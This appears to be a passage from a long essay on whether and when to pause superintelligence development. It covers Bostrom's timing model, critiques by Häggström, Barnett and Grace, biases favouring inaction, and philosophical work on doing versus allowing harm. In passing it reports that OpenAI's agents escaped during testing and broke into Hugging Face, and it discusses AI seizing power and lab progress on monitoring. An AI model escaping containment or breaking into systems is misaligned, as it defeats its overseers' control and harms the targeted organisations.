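Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 140.

This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence had no effect on ageing and people could expect only 60 more years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The model also doesn't compare launching now with launching later. A patient might be wise to accept a very dangerous operation if the only alternative is never having one, but if a better surgeon will be available in a month, it might be wiser to wait.

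### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, Bostrom lets the risk fall as researchers make AI safer, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. His timing model uses these quantities:

- t is the number of years until launch.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch. An average of 40 remaining years gives m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
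- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which that risk falls. If it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives r ≈ 0.105.

After t years, the risk is p₀e^(−rt), and someone alive today has a probability e^(−m₀t) of still being alive. The average number of years that people have left is therefore

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

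The first part is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

At the best launch date, waiting a moment longer makes no difference to E. Setting the derivative of E to zero and multiplying by m₁e^(m₀t) gives

m₁ − m₀ + p₀(m₀ + r)e^(−rt) = 0.

Solving for t gives the best delay:

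t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

The left side of the preceding equation decreases as t grows, so life expectancy rises until t* and falls afterwards. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, life expectancy falls from the start and the best delay is zero.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) is about 5.37. With a starting risk of 50%, the expression inside the logarithm is 2.68, and t* is about 9.4 years. With a starting risk of 20%, the expression is 1.07, and t* is about 0.7 years. With a starting risk of 5%, it is only 0.27, so the best choice is to launch at once.

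The best time to launch may still be more dangerous than people expect. Under these assumptions, people who want to live as long as possible on average should wait until the risk that everybody dies has fallen to 1/5.37, or about 18.6%, and then launch. This holds whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%.

According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the longest waits are justified when progress on safety is slow but still worth waiting for. People who face a 50% risk should launch immediately if the risk isn't falling, since waiting would gain them nothing. They should wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year, but only 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year, because the safety work is soon done.

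The model also gives a break-even rule for any pattern of progress. Let p be the risk now. During each year of waiting, a fraction m₀ of people die who would otherwise have had a probability 1 − p of getting the long life. The survivors get an extra ordinary year, but that is worth only 1/1,400 of the long life, which is m₁. So waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls each year by more than

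m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

If the risk is 20%, a year's delay has to reduce it by about 1.9 percentage points (0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007). If the risk is 50%, the delay has to reduce it by only about 1.2 points, because the people who die while waiting lose a 50% chance of a long life.

However, the model overstates the harm of a short wait because it gives everyone the same chance of dying this year, regardless of age. Its 2.5% annual death rate would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8%. At that rate, a year's delay at 20% risk only has to lower the risk by about 0.55 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the best wait would then be several years instead of eight months. This correction matters less for long delays, because the people alive today will die at a higher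 rate as they age.

### Discounting, and "swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Most people would probably care less about a year of life in the thirtieth century than about next year. Bostrom allows for this by discounting, which means giving later years less weight. With a discount rate of ρ, the best delay becomes

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

In the simple model, discounting at 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%, because the 1,400 years are then worth only about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years about 18. Discounting has less effect on the best delay, which grows from 9.4 years to 11.3 if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

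Discounting can also favor a shorter wait. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, impatient people want it sooner. When Bostrom assumes it would be twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the same wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers risk aversion. Few people would bet their lives on a coin flip for the chance to double the years they have left, so an extra year may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Its best delays when the risk falls by 10% a year are as follows.

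| Starting risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, later life twice as good | The same, with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

So far, researchers have made progress at a steady rate. But Bostrom thinks they will learn much faster once they can study the actual system and use it to help with their research. Amodei gave a similar reason for thinking that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense.

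In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system will be ready in five years, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system is ready, the risk falls at 70% a year for about three and a half months, then at 25% a year for the next twelve. Those sixteen months remove about 48% of the risk that remains when the system is ready, while the five years before them remove 41% of the initial risk. If nobody can change when the system arrives and the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. If people can make it arrive sooner and the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to get the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

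Bostrom sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suggests developing the capability quickly and then being prepared to slow down before full deployment, when extra time is likely to be most useful.

The advice depends heavily on that burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has measured. Waiting before launch may also be unsafe. In the model, AI can wipe people out only at the moment of launch, but OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them. A developer can also slow down only if no competitor is close behind. Bostrom would like the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, but he says any lead is currently only a few months, so the pause might end long before 1.3 years had passed.

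Bostrom doesn't think his models settle what governments should do. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, or drive development into military programmes and less careful countries. Companies might also stockpile chips and improve their algorithms during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. Even if a perfect pause would be a good idea, these are reasons to doubt that a government can choose a delay as neatly as Bostrom does in his equation.

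### Preferences and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, and he was shocked by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He thinks that an average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

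Someone who suspects bias could reply that a biased person would say exactly this, because people rarely think of ordinary death as a risk they are already taking. Häggström considers a version of this reply, that people are confused about what they really want, and calls it paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he does oppose offering people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

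Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, so he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the grandmother's hopes for people born after she dies. Häggström says he cares about future generations.

The surgery comparison also makes consent look simpler than it is. A heart patient can decide for herself, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch. Under his formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year and there is no discounting, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch as soon as the risk is below 48%, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait until it is below 13%. They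 could disagree about the date without either of them being biased.

Häggström thinks that developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers a similar objection by separating the question of who should decide from the question of what the trade-offs are. A patient makes the final decision about her operation, but an analysis of the trade-offs can still help her. That distinction is fair, but it means that the analysis can't show that anyone is entitled to launch superintelligence.

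Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that people should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from one moral view that Bostrom examined. Bostrom has said that he wouldn't endorse the purely person-affecting view, all things considered, and that he studies it because it may be part of a more complicated truth. But his abstract opens by stating flatly that developing superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette, so it is easy to see why readers took the bold claim from it.

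Häggström feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead even faster. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown.

### Killing 97% of people to save the rest

One reader of the paper noticed a disturbing consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence arrives. The simple model would then treat two very different cases as equal. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die so that the other 3% can have the 1,400 years. The average in both cases is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is slightly better than 40.

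Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous. The reader then argues that the first is even worse if we care at all about future generations. The 3% who survive the second deal can have children and rebuild, but the first carries a 97% chance that nobody is left. So anyone who would refuse the second deal should refuse the first. The objection doesn't depend on the 97% figure, since launching at the timing model's 18.6% risk has the same average result as killing 18.6% of people for the benefit of the others.

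Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. Some people object to unequal results as well as unequal chances. In the first deal everyone shares the same fate, while in the second a few people live for centuries because the rest died.

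These are good reasons to think the deals are different, but the one about killing raises a problem for Bostrom's side. If killing people is morally different from letting them die, there may also be a moral difference between deaths from disease and deaths caused by a machine that somebody chose to switch on. Bostrom counts those deaths equally in his life-expectancy calculations.

### The weight of future generations

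The new paper may surprise people who know Bostrom's earlier work. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that people who want to maximise total well-being should care much more about safety than speed. He estimated that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ humans at a time. Every second of delay in settling them therefore loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

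This is a weak argument for hurrying, because extinction would lose far more than any likely delay. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion, a delay of ten million years would waste 1% of that time. Making extinction one percentage point less likely would save as much on average. A pause of a year or a decade would waste very little by comparison.

The 2003 essay also has a short section on the person-affecting view, and this different moral view led Bostrom to a different conclusion. People who care mainly about those already alive should put more emphasis on speed, because new technology has to arrive before those people die. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The 2026 paper weighs these risks numerically.

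Barnett thinks the argument from astronomical waste fails for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist and might build its own civilisation. He agrees that this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who died. But AI could also save those same people from disease, so he would compare the deaths it might cause directly with the deaths it could prevent, and leave out the 10²³ potential future people.

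This reply works only if a civilisation of machines would be about as valuable as a human one. If the machines had no experiences, or filled the galaxy with things nobody would have reason to value, almost everything Bostrom hoped for in 2003 would still be lost. Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that only biological creatures can matter morally. Even if he is right, machines that matter morally might still build a terrible civilisation.

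Barnett also argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over a billion years, so we should concentrate on the next few decades. That is sensible for housing policy, but human extinction has a predictable long-term effect. If every human being dies in 2035, there will be none in 3035. It is hard to know whether a delay now would lower the chance of extinction or only postpone it. Barnett is right that supporters of delay have to show that it would lower the chance, and they can't show this by pointing to the large number of people who might exist in the future.

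People can give future generations some weight without letting them outweigh everyone alive. The reader who noticed the consequence of Bostrom's footnote also applied the timing model to people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those who come later. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Purely person-affecting reasoning gives a wait of 9.4 years, when launching would have an 18.6% chance of killing everyone. People willing to give up that tenth would wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

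## The view that bias favours carrying on at the present speed

The pace of AI development here means how fast capabilities advance without new rules. In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, a patient who does nothing goes without her operation. AI development continues even if governments do nothing, because companies go on building more capable systems until somebody stops them. So if people are too attached to whatever happens by default, and too forgiving of harm that comes from not acting, governments and voters will be too slow to restrain AI.

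### Why doing nothing may not feel like a decision

People seldom evaluate something they think is inevitable. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that many leading proponents of AI see the arrival of superintelligence, or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), this way. It cites Altman's statement that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". That statement does not claim that AGI is inevitable, since people can know how to build something and never build it. The blogger natezsharpe describes the attitude better in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, complaining after a twelve-week course on AI safety that certain circles treat AGI's arrival as "axiomatic" and discuss only when it will come, how disruptive it will be and whether anyone can align it with human aims. A legislator who thinks like this may not notice that leaving the law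 unchanged is a choice.

The legislator also risks less blame if she leaves AI alone. Suppose her legislature passes no rule, and two years later an AI system shuts down a hundred hospitals. Investigators will blame the company that built the system and perhaps the criminal who misused it. They will struggle to blame her, because hundreds of colleagues also did nothing and nobody can say which unwritten bill would have prevented the attack. If the legislature passes a bad restriction, the public record will show who sponsored and signed it and when, so the companies and investors who lose money because of it will know whom to complain about.

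Her own feelings may push her the same way. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making*, a 2023 review of psychological research, describes a tendency to regret a wrong decision more if it departed from the default. Someone who expects to feel that regret will want a stronger case for restricting AI than for leaving it alone.

This part of the argument depends on the law allowing AI development unless somebody forbids it. An official who must approve every new drug faces the opposite incentive, because newspapers will name her if she approves a harmful drug but probably won't if she delays a cure. Governments can also be heavily blamed for inaction when they ignore a well-publicised warning. After the warnings of 2026, a legislator might find it hard to defend inaction by claiming not to have been warned.

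### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

Katja Grace gave an early statement of this view in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She was mostly criticising people who already feared that AI might kill everyone. They had spent about fifteen years trying to work out how to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but they dismissed slowing AI down as hopeless because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She thought they were much less ambitious about slowing AI down than about designing it well.

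One of several causes Grace suspected is that asking for slower AI feels like interfering with someone else's project, so it seems to need more justification than getting on with one's own work. This is close to omission bias, because the people building AI can carry on without explaining themselves, while anyone who wants to interrupt them has to justify it. Some of her colleagues described pushing for a slowdown as betraying their friends in AI research. Grace answered that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to be careful doesn't betray them.

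Another cause, according to Grace, is a habit of treating every limited effect as either zero or infinite. If a delay can't last forever, people count it as no delay, and if a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they call it worthless. Grace admits that this diagnosis may be unfair. But she is right that a delay of a couple of years could matter, since safety researchers would have more time to work and public opinion can change quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020.

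Her best evidence against inevitability is that people often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, although they have no explicit agreement to hold back and these technologies might make them more competitive. A technology can also be delayed without anyone objecting to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

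These cases show that people can choose not to develop a technology, but they are a problem for the view that bias generally favours technology. Blocking a vaccine trial for thirty years while people die of the disease looks like omission bias in favour of caution. The difference may be that medical trials need permission and AI training mostly doesn't, so the same bias could delay vaccines while letting AI development continue. Slowing an industry that already has products, staff and investors is also harder than never starting one.

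### Progress bias

In *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (2019), the bioethicist Bjørn Hofmann objected to the idea that status quo bias explains resistance to new technology. From the debate about human enhancement, he concluded that status quo bias may be only one influence among many, and not an especially strong one. He proposed the term "progress bias" for the various causes of unwarranted optimism about science and technology, which he thought might be as powerful as status quo bias.

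Hofmann's *Biases in bioethics* (2023) defines progress bias more narrowly, as a tendency to argue for something because it symbolises novelty and progress. Hofmann connects it with "adoption addiction", which means being more interested in shiny new technologies than in getting rid of old ones that work badly. For example, a hospital might buy a surgical robot because it looks modern, but keep paying for a useless test because nobody wants to review old tests.

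Progress bias normally conflicts with status quo bias, because one favours what is new and the other favours what already exists. With AI, both could favour inaction. Companies will keep releasing new systems if nobody intervenes, so a minister who loves novelty and a minister who hates changing the law can both be content to do nothing. Hofmann also lists "normalcy bias", a reluctance to plan for a disaster that has never happened or happened very long ago, which could make both ministers too relaxed about an AI catastrophe.

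It is harder to show that progress bias influences governments. *Round hole, square peg*, a 2019 analysis of Norwegian health policy documents, found enthusiasm for innovation throughout. The documents presented a health service based on technology as inevitable, and often hinted at what would go wrong without it instead of discussing its wider social effects. One described digital health as the most important revolution in healthcare since modern medicines, vaccines or even clean water. That claim is hard to take seriously, but officials write such documents to promote a policy and may be more sober when deciding what to buy.

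Hofmann doesn't measure the strength of any bias either, since his 2023 article is a catalogue of biases that might affect work in bioethics. He accepts that people can be unreasonably hostile to innovation as well as unreasonably keen on it. He can also be too quick to label a claim as biased. He gives the claim that more intelligence is better than normal intelligence as an example of "extension bias", the assumption that more of something is better than less. But Bostrom and Ord gave reasons for that claim, and calling it a bias doesn't refute them. Technology has made people much healthier and richer, so some optimism about it is a response to the evidence.

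### Profit, rivalry and considered belief

Someone can want AI to advance quickly without caring what the default is. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI. An investor who opposes a slowdown because she would lose money is being selfish, but she isn't showing status quo bias. One way to tell the difference is to imagine that a pause is already in force. She would want to end it, whereas someone merely attached to the default would support it.

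Even supporters of a slowdown often blame competition. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI who signed the July 2026 open letter, told Axios that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no laboratory had made enough progress on controlling and monitoring AI to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company can share that belief and still keep going because it expects its rivals to, so status quo bias isn't needed to explain its decision.

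Rivalry may be a bad reason to hurry all the same. Grace imagines two players who each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. But suppose there is a probability p that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10. A player who builds alone can expect

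10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p,

compared with 0 if neither builds. If the rival is building anyway, joining in yields −1 − 10p, while holding back yields −10, because the player who holds back loses 10 units to either the disaster or the rival.

With these numbers, a player should always build if the risk is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, the best choice is to do what the rival does. Two governments would therefore both hold back if each expected the other to, but race if they expected a race. So the belief that AI is inevitable could help make it true, even if everyone is perfectly rational.

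Grace made up the numbers, and human extinction is much worse than losing a race. If destruction is a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 0.9%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because a player who holds back while the rival builds faces the same disaster. For almost any plausible level of risk, the outcome then depends on what each player expects the other to do. In the game, a second builder adds no danger, but a real race probably makes both sides more careless.

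Some people have thought about the risks and still want to go fast. Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025) argues that most people are on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from "not being dead". Barnett replied in the discussion below it that people often disagree about values, such as how bad it would be to delay medicine that could save our ageing parents, as well as about facts. He put the chance of AI directly causing human extinction within thirty years at about 4%, and doubted that a year's pause would reduce it much.

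Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought that a well-timed two-year pause could cut the risk of AI seizing power by a third or a half. People who accept Barnett's estimate and people who accept Greenblatt's will want different policies. Some disagreements in the same discussion were about values rather than estimates. One commenter welcomed the prospect of a universe containing only intelligence, and didn't much mind whether that intelligence was human.

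Greenblatt suggests that status quo bias may be important, because people may see a difference between taking an extra risk to speed up AI and refusing a delay that would remove the same risk. Another participant in the discussion doubted that any government would knowingly accept even a small chance of extinction to get AGI a year sooner. Greenblatt answered that governments already seem to tolerate huge risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce with some sacrifice. The comparison is fair, though rivalry also explains much of nuclear policy.

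### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Barnett's main reply to supporters of a pause is that they may not be able to end it. He argued this in a 2023 online debate, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. A moratorium on above-ground nuclear weapons tests led to a lasting ban, as did various moratoriums on genetic engineering. Nuclear regulators became so strict that the United States almost stopped building nuclear power plants for decades. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a nuclear moratorium meant to last three months, which became part of a wider plan to close all its nuclear plants.

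A pause on AI could last for similar reasons. Barnett doubted that companies could prove a system safe within decades if the law required it. Governments might also keep extending the pause for fear that capabilities would jump when it ended. People who feared for their jobs or simply wanted to keep the status quo might take over the campaign for a pause. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions.

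That possibility should affect how people judge even a short pause. Suppose a legislature wants to stop for one year, and there is a 20% chance that the pause lasts ten. Its average length is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 years,

so anyone counting the patients who die while they wait should count nearly three years of them.

Barnett's own historical account includes pauses that ended, such as the moratoriums on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and on experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014. Grace found the fear that AI research would never restart too wild to argue against usefully. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, says in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that it is very unlikely humanity will never build AGI. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, didn't believe governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it was pointless.

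Alexander was only partly reassured. He expected a pause to be temporary because better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train powerful AI on a laptop. But he pointed out that nobody a century ago would have expected California to make it nearly impossible to build houses. He also thought a world without AI had at least a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe or severe decline within a hundred years, and he put the chance that AI would destroy the world at 20%. He still supported short, carefully designed pauses.

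More recently, OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and still released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, as Axios reported. However, a company can lift its own pause whenever it likes, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a pause written into law.

Barnett's reply also gives the other side some support. He worries partly that people would grow attached to a pause, and in the very long run might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural. If people can support a pause merely because they are used to it, they can support unrestricted development for the same reason. *AI pause the case for ASAP* uses a similar effect to argue for pausing, saying that many people now think a pause is impossible and that one success would make the next much easier. Both sides expect the first pause to change what seems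 normal, but they disagree about whether that would be good.

Attachment to the status quo could even help bring about a pause. Manheim thought an international moratorium was possible largely because countries "will be motivated to preserve the status quo". He may have meant their power and borders, which advanced AI could threaten, so a government might interrupt the current course of AI development to protect them.

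Barnett's other reasons for expecting a long pause don't depend on bias. A sudden jump in capability would be a real danger, and a legal requirement to prove safety would keep AI off the market even if voters had no attachment to the pause. Development has its own sources of inertia, including the money investors have already spent and the products people rely on.

Legislators could try to use inertia by passing a pause that expires unless they vote to renew it, so that ending the pause is the default. But Germany's moratorium also had a time limit, of three months, and the country still closed its nuclear plants.

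## The view that treating acts and omissions differently is justified

Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so someone who refuses to risk killing people, even to save a larger number, may be following a sound moral rule rather than showing a bias. People who accuse others of omission bias usually assume instead that a death counts the same whether someone caused it or failed to prevent it.

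The reversal test can't refute this view, because it only concerns whether a change would have good consequences. Bostrom and Ord write that it "cannot fully address" objections based on moral constraints, which are rules against treating people in certain ways even to achieve a good result. Someone could accept that faster AI development would probably save lives on balance and still think that speeding it up is wrong. To show that this person is biased, a critic has to argue against the constraint itself.

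### Two rescues

In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot describes two cases in which rescuers in a jeep are hurrying to save five people from the tide. In Rescue I, they hear about one other person in danger elsewhere, and leave him to die because they have no time to save him as well. In Rescue II, they can reach the five only by driving over a man who is trapped on the narrow road ahead but otherwise in no danger. Both times the choice is between one death and five, but Foot expects most of us to agree that the rescuers may abandon the man in Rescue I and may not run over the man in Rescue II.

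Her explanation is that we may not start a sequence of events that kills someone, or keep one going, although we may sometimes let one run its course. She connects this with people's right to be left alone and the right they sometimes have to be helped. Interfering with someone usually requires a better reason than withholding help. Saving five people is a good enough reason not to help the man in Rescue I, but not to crush the man in Rescue II.

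The rescuers wouldn't be trying to kill him, and would be glad if he survived, but Foot thinks that makes little difference. In an earlier paper, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she imagines a hospital that could save five patients by making a certain gas. Making it would also release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who can't be moved. His death would be a side effect, but she thinks the hospital must not make the gas. AI developers don't want to hurt anyone either, so the hospital is a better comparison for them than a murderer.

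Doing harm is also different from moving one's body. An actor who fails to turn up on opening night ruins the play. A doctor who switches off a respirator has acted, but Foot thinks this is morally the same as letting the patient die. The psychologists' distinction between acts and omissions therefore only roughly matches the moral one.

### Whose body is it?

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, uses rights to defend a version of Foot's view that interfering is usually harder to justify than not helping. If only total gains and losses mattered, the jeep could run over the man on the road unless he stood to lose more than other people stood to gain, and his own wishes would make no difference. Quinn concludes that his body would then seem "to belong to the human community" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). He thinks something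 is really yours only if your say over it can sometimes override the greater needs of others.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't explain why people need protection against harm in particular. Nothing Quinn says rules out giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body instead. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to provide the missing explanation with two cases about Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital. In the first case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it with his car, but then he wouldn't reach the hospital in time. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Woollard thinks Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second.

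She argues that a person's body belongs to him only if others normally mustn't damage it without his consent and he normally isn't obliged to put it at the service of their needs. Victor's body wouldn't really belong to Victor if Bob were allowed to push the boulder, and Bob's wouldn't really belong to Bob if he had to sacrifice his life to stop it. A rule against doing harm, together with permission to allow it, protects them both, but a rule about the upper half of the body would not.

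The protection is strong but not absolute. Woollard accepts that a council may dig up someone's garden to maintain public utilities, and that people may talk even though their voices make tiny vibrations in others' ears. But she thinks the rule has to hold in at least some cases of life and death, or it protects people in name only. The position in *Doing and Allowing* is easier to defend than an absolute ban. Foot, too, never claimed that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, however many lives are at stake.

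### The case against the distinction

James Rachels gave the best-known argument against this view. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes to the bathroom planning to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thinks Jones is just as bad as Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

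Foot replies that adults owe children special care, so Jones broke a strict duty to rescue the boy. It doesn't follow that letting someone die is as bad as killing when there is no such duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn replies that the distinction concerns how hard it is to justify what someone does, rather than how wicked it is when unjustified. For example, the police need less justification than a neighbour to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they can be equally wicked.

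Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, found a flaw in Rachels's reasoning. Rachels assumes that if killing is worse than letting die in one case, it must be worse in every case. That would follow if each feature of an action added a fixed amount to how good or bad the action is. But the features may interact, so the difference between killing and letting die could matter in some cases and not in others.

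Kagan's own challenge is to say what the distinction is. One answer is that a person does harm if the harm wouldn't have happened had he never existed. But suppose a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, yet the king clearly lets him die rather than killing him. Another answer is that a person does harm if the harm wouldn't have happened had he behaved differently. But then anyone who lets a stranger drown when he could have saved her has done harm, and there is no distinction left.

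Jonathan Bennett thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm is real but morally trivial. Roughly, you do harm if most of the ways you could have moved would have avoided it, and you allow harm if most of them wouldn't have. If you pour salt on a slug, almost anything else you could have done would have spared it. If you leave it in the path of a car, almost anything else you could have done would have left it there too. It is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter morally. Bennett suggests that killing seems worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid, and that when the two are equally hard to avoid, neither is worse.

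Quinn has a good counterexample to Bennett's account. If Henry moves at all, he will set off a motion detector and blow up Bill. Because most of the ways Henry could move would kill Bill, Bennett's account implies that if Henry waves his arm, he merely allows Bill's death, which can't be right. Bennett answers that people have poor intuitions about such contrived situations, because staying still is hardly ever the only way to avoid a disaster.

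Woollard's account gives the expected answer in both awkward cases. Waving an arm is part of the chain of events that kills Bill, whereas the king's failure to provide food is only a background condition of his brother's death. However, a review of her later book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, finds that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm. The critics have shown that the distinction is hard to define, which is a reason to be less confident in it. But cruelty is also hard to define, and few people conclude from this that it doesn't matter.

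### Imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed

In this debate, the pace of AI development means how soon a developer builds a model with some dangerous capability. Building it may start a chain of events that kills people who never agreed to the risk, while holding back allows people to go on dying of diseases the model might have cured. Foot says we may divert a flood towards a place where fewer people will drown, but we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people. Building superintelligence to end disease looks more like starting a flood than diverting one.

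However, Foot's flood will certainly drown people, while AI may not kill anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an act can count as doing harm even if the harm wasn't certain to happen. If a woman poisons someone's meals and he dies, she has killed him, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving. Likewise, if a model causes a disaster, its developer will have done harm.

It is less clear how large a risk someone may take beforehand. If nobody were allowed to do anything that might kill a stranger, nobody could drive to work. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that the problem is even worse, because almost everything we do will harm someone in the distant future in ways we can't foresee. If doing harm is especially hard to justify, it seems we should do as little as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, they think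 the unforeseeable benefits of our actions don't solve this problem, because doing good has no special importance to match that of doing harm.

Charlotte Unruh's reply focuses on whether an action raises anyone's risk, judged in advance. This seems the right focus. Catching a bus this morning might lead to a death in the year 2300, but it gives us no reason to think that anyone is more likely to die. Building a model that its own makers consider dangerous does give us such a reason. A constraint on imposing foreseeable risks would therefore permit catching a bus but still apply to building such a model.

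One rough way to include such a constraint is to count each death that a developer causes as w deaths that it merely allows. The opening example's condition for waiting a year, that the expected deaths avoided (Δp × N) exceed the patients lost to the delay (D), then becomes

w × Δp × N > D.

With a million patients, eight billion people at risk and w = 10, the developer should wait if waiting cuts the risk by more than one in 80,000. If w were 1, the threshold would be one in 8,000. The value of 10 is invented, and Quinn and Woollard give no such figure. But the calculation shows that someone can take the distinction seriously without forbidding every risk.

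The sum goes wrong, though, when a rival would build the same model anyway. Waiting then hardly changes the probability of disaster, so Δp is close to zero and the sum implies that the developer should go ahead, however large w is. An example from Howard-Snyder suggests otherwise. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed at home sick, his colleague Hans would have done the same. Franz has still killed the prisoner, and Hans's availability is no excuse. If the constraint works like this, a developer should ask how likely its own model is to kill people, as well as how much difference waiting would make.

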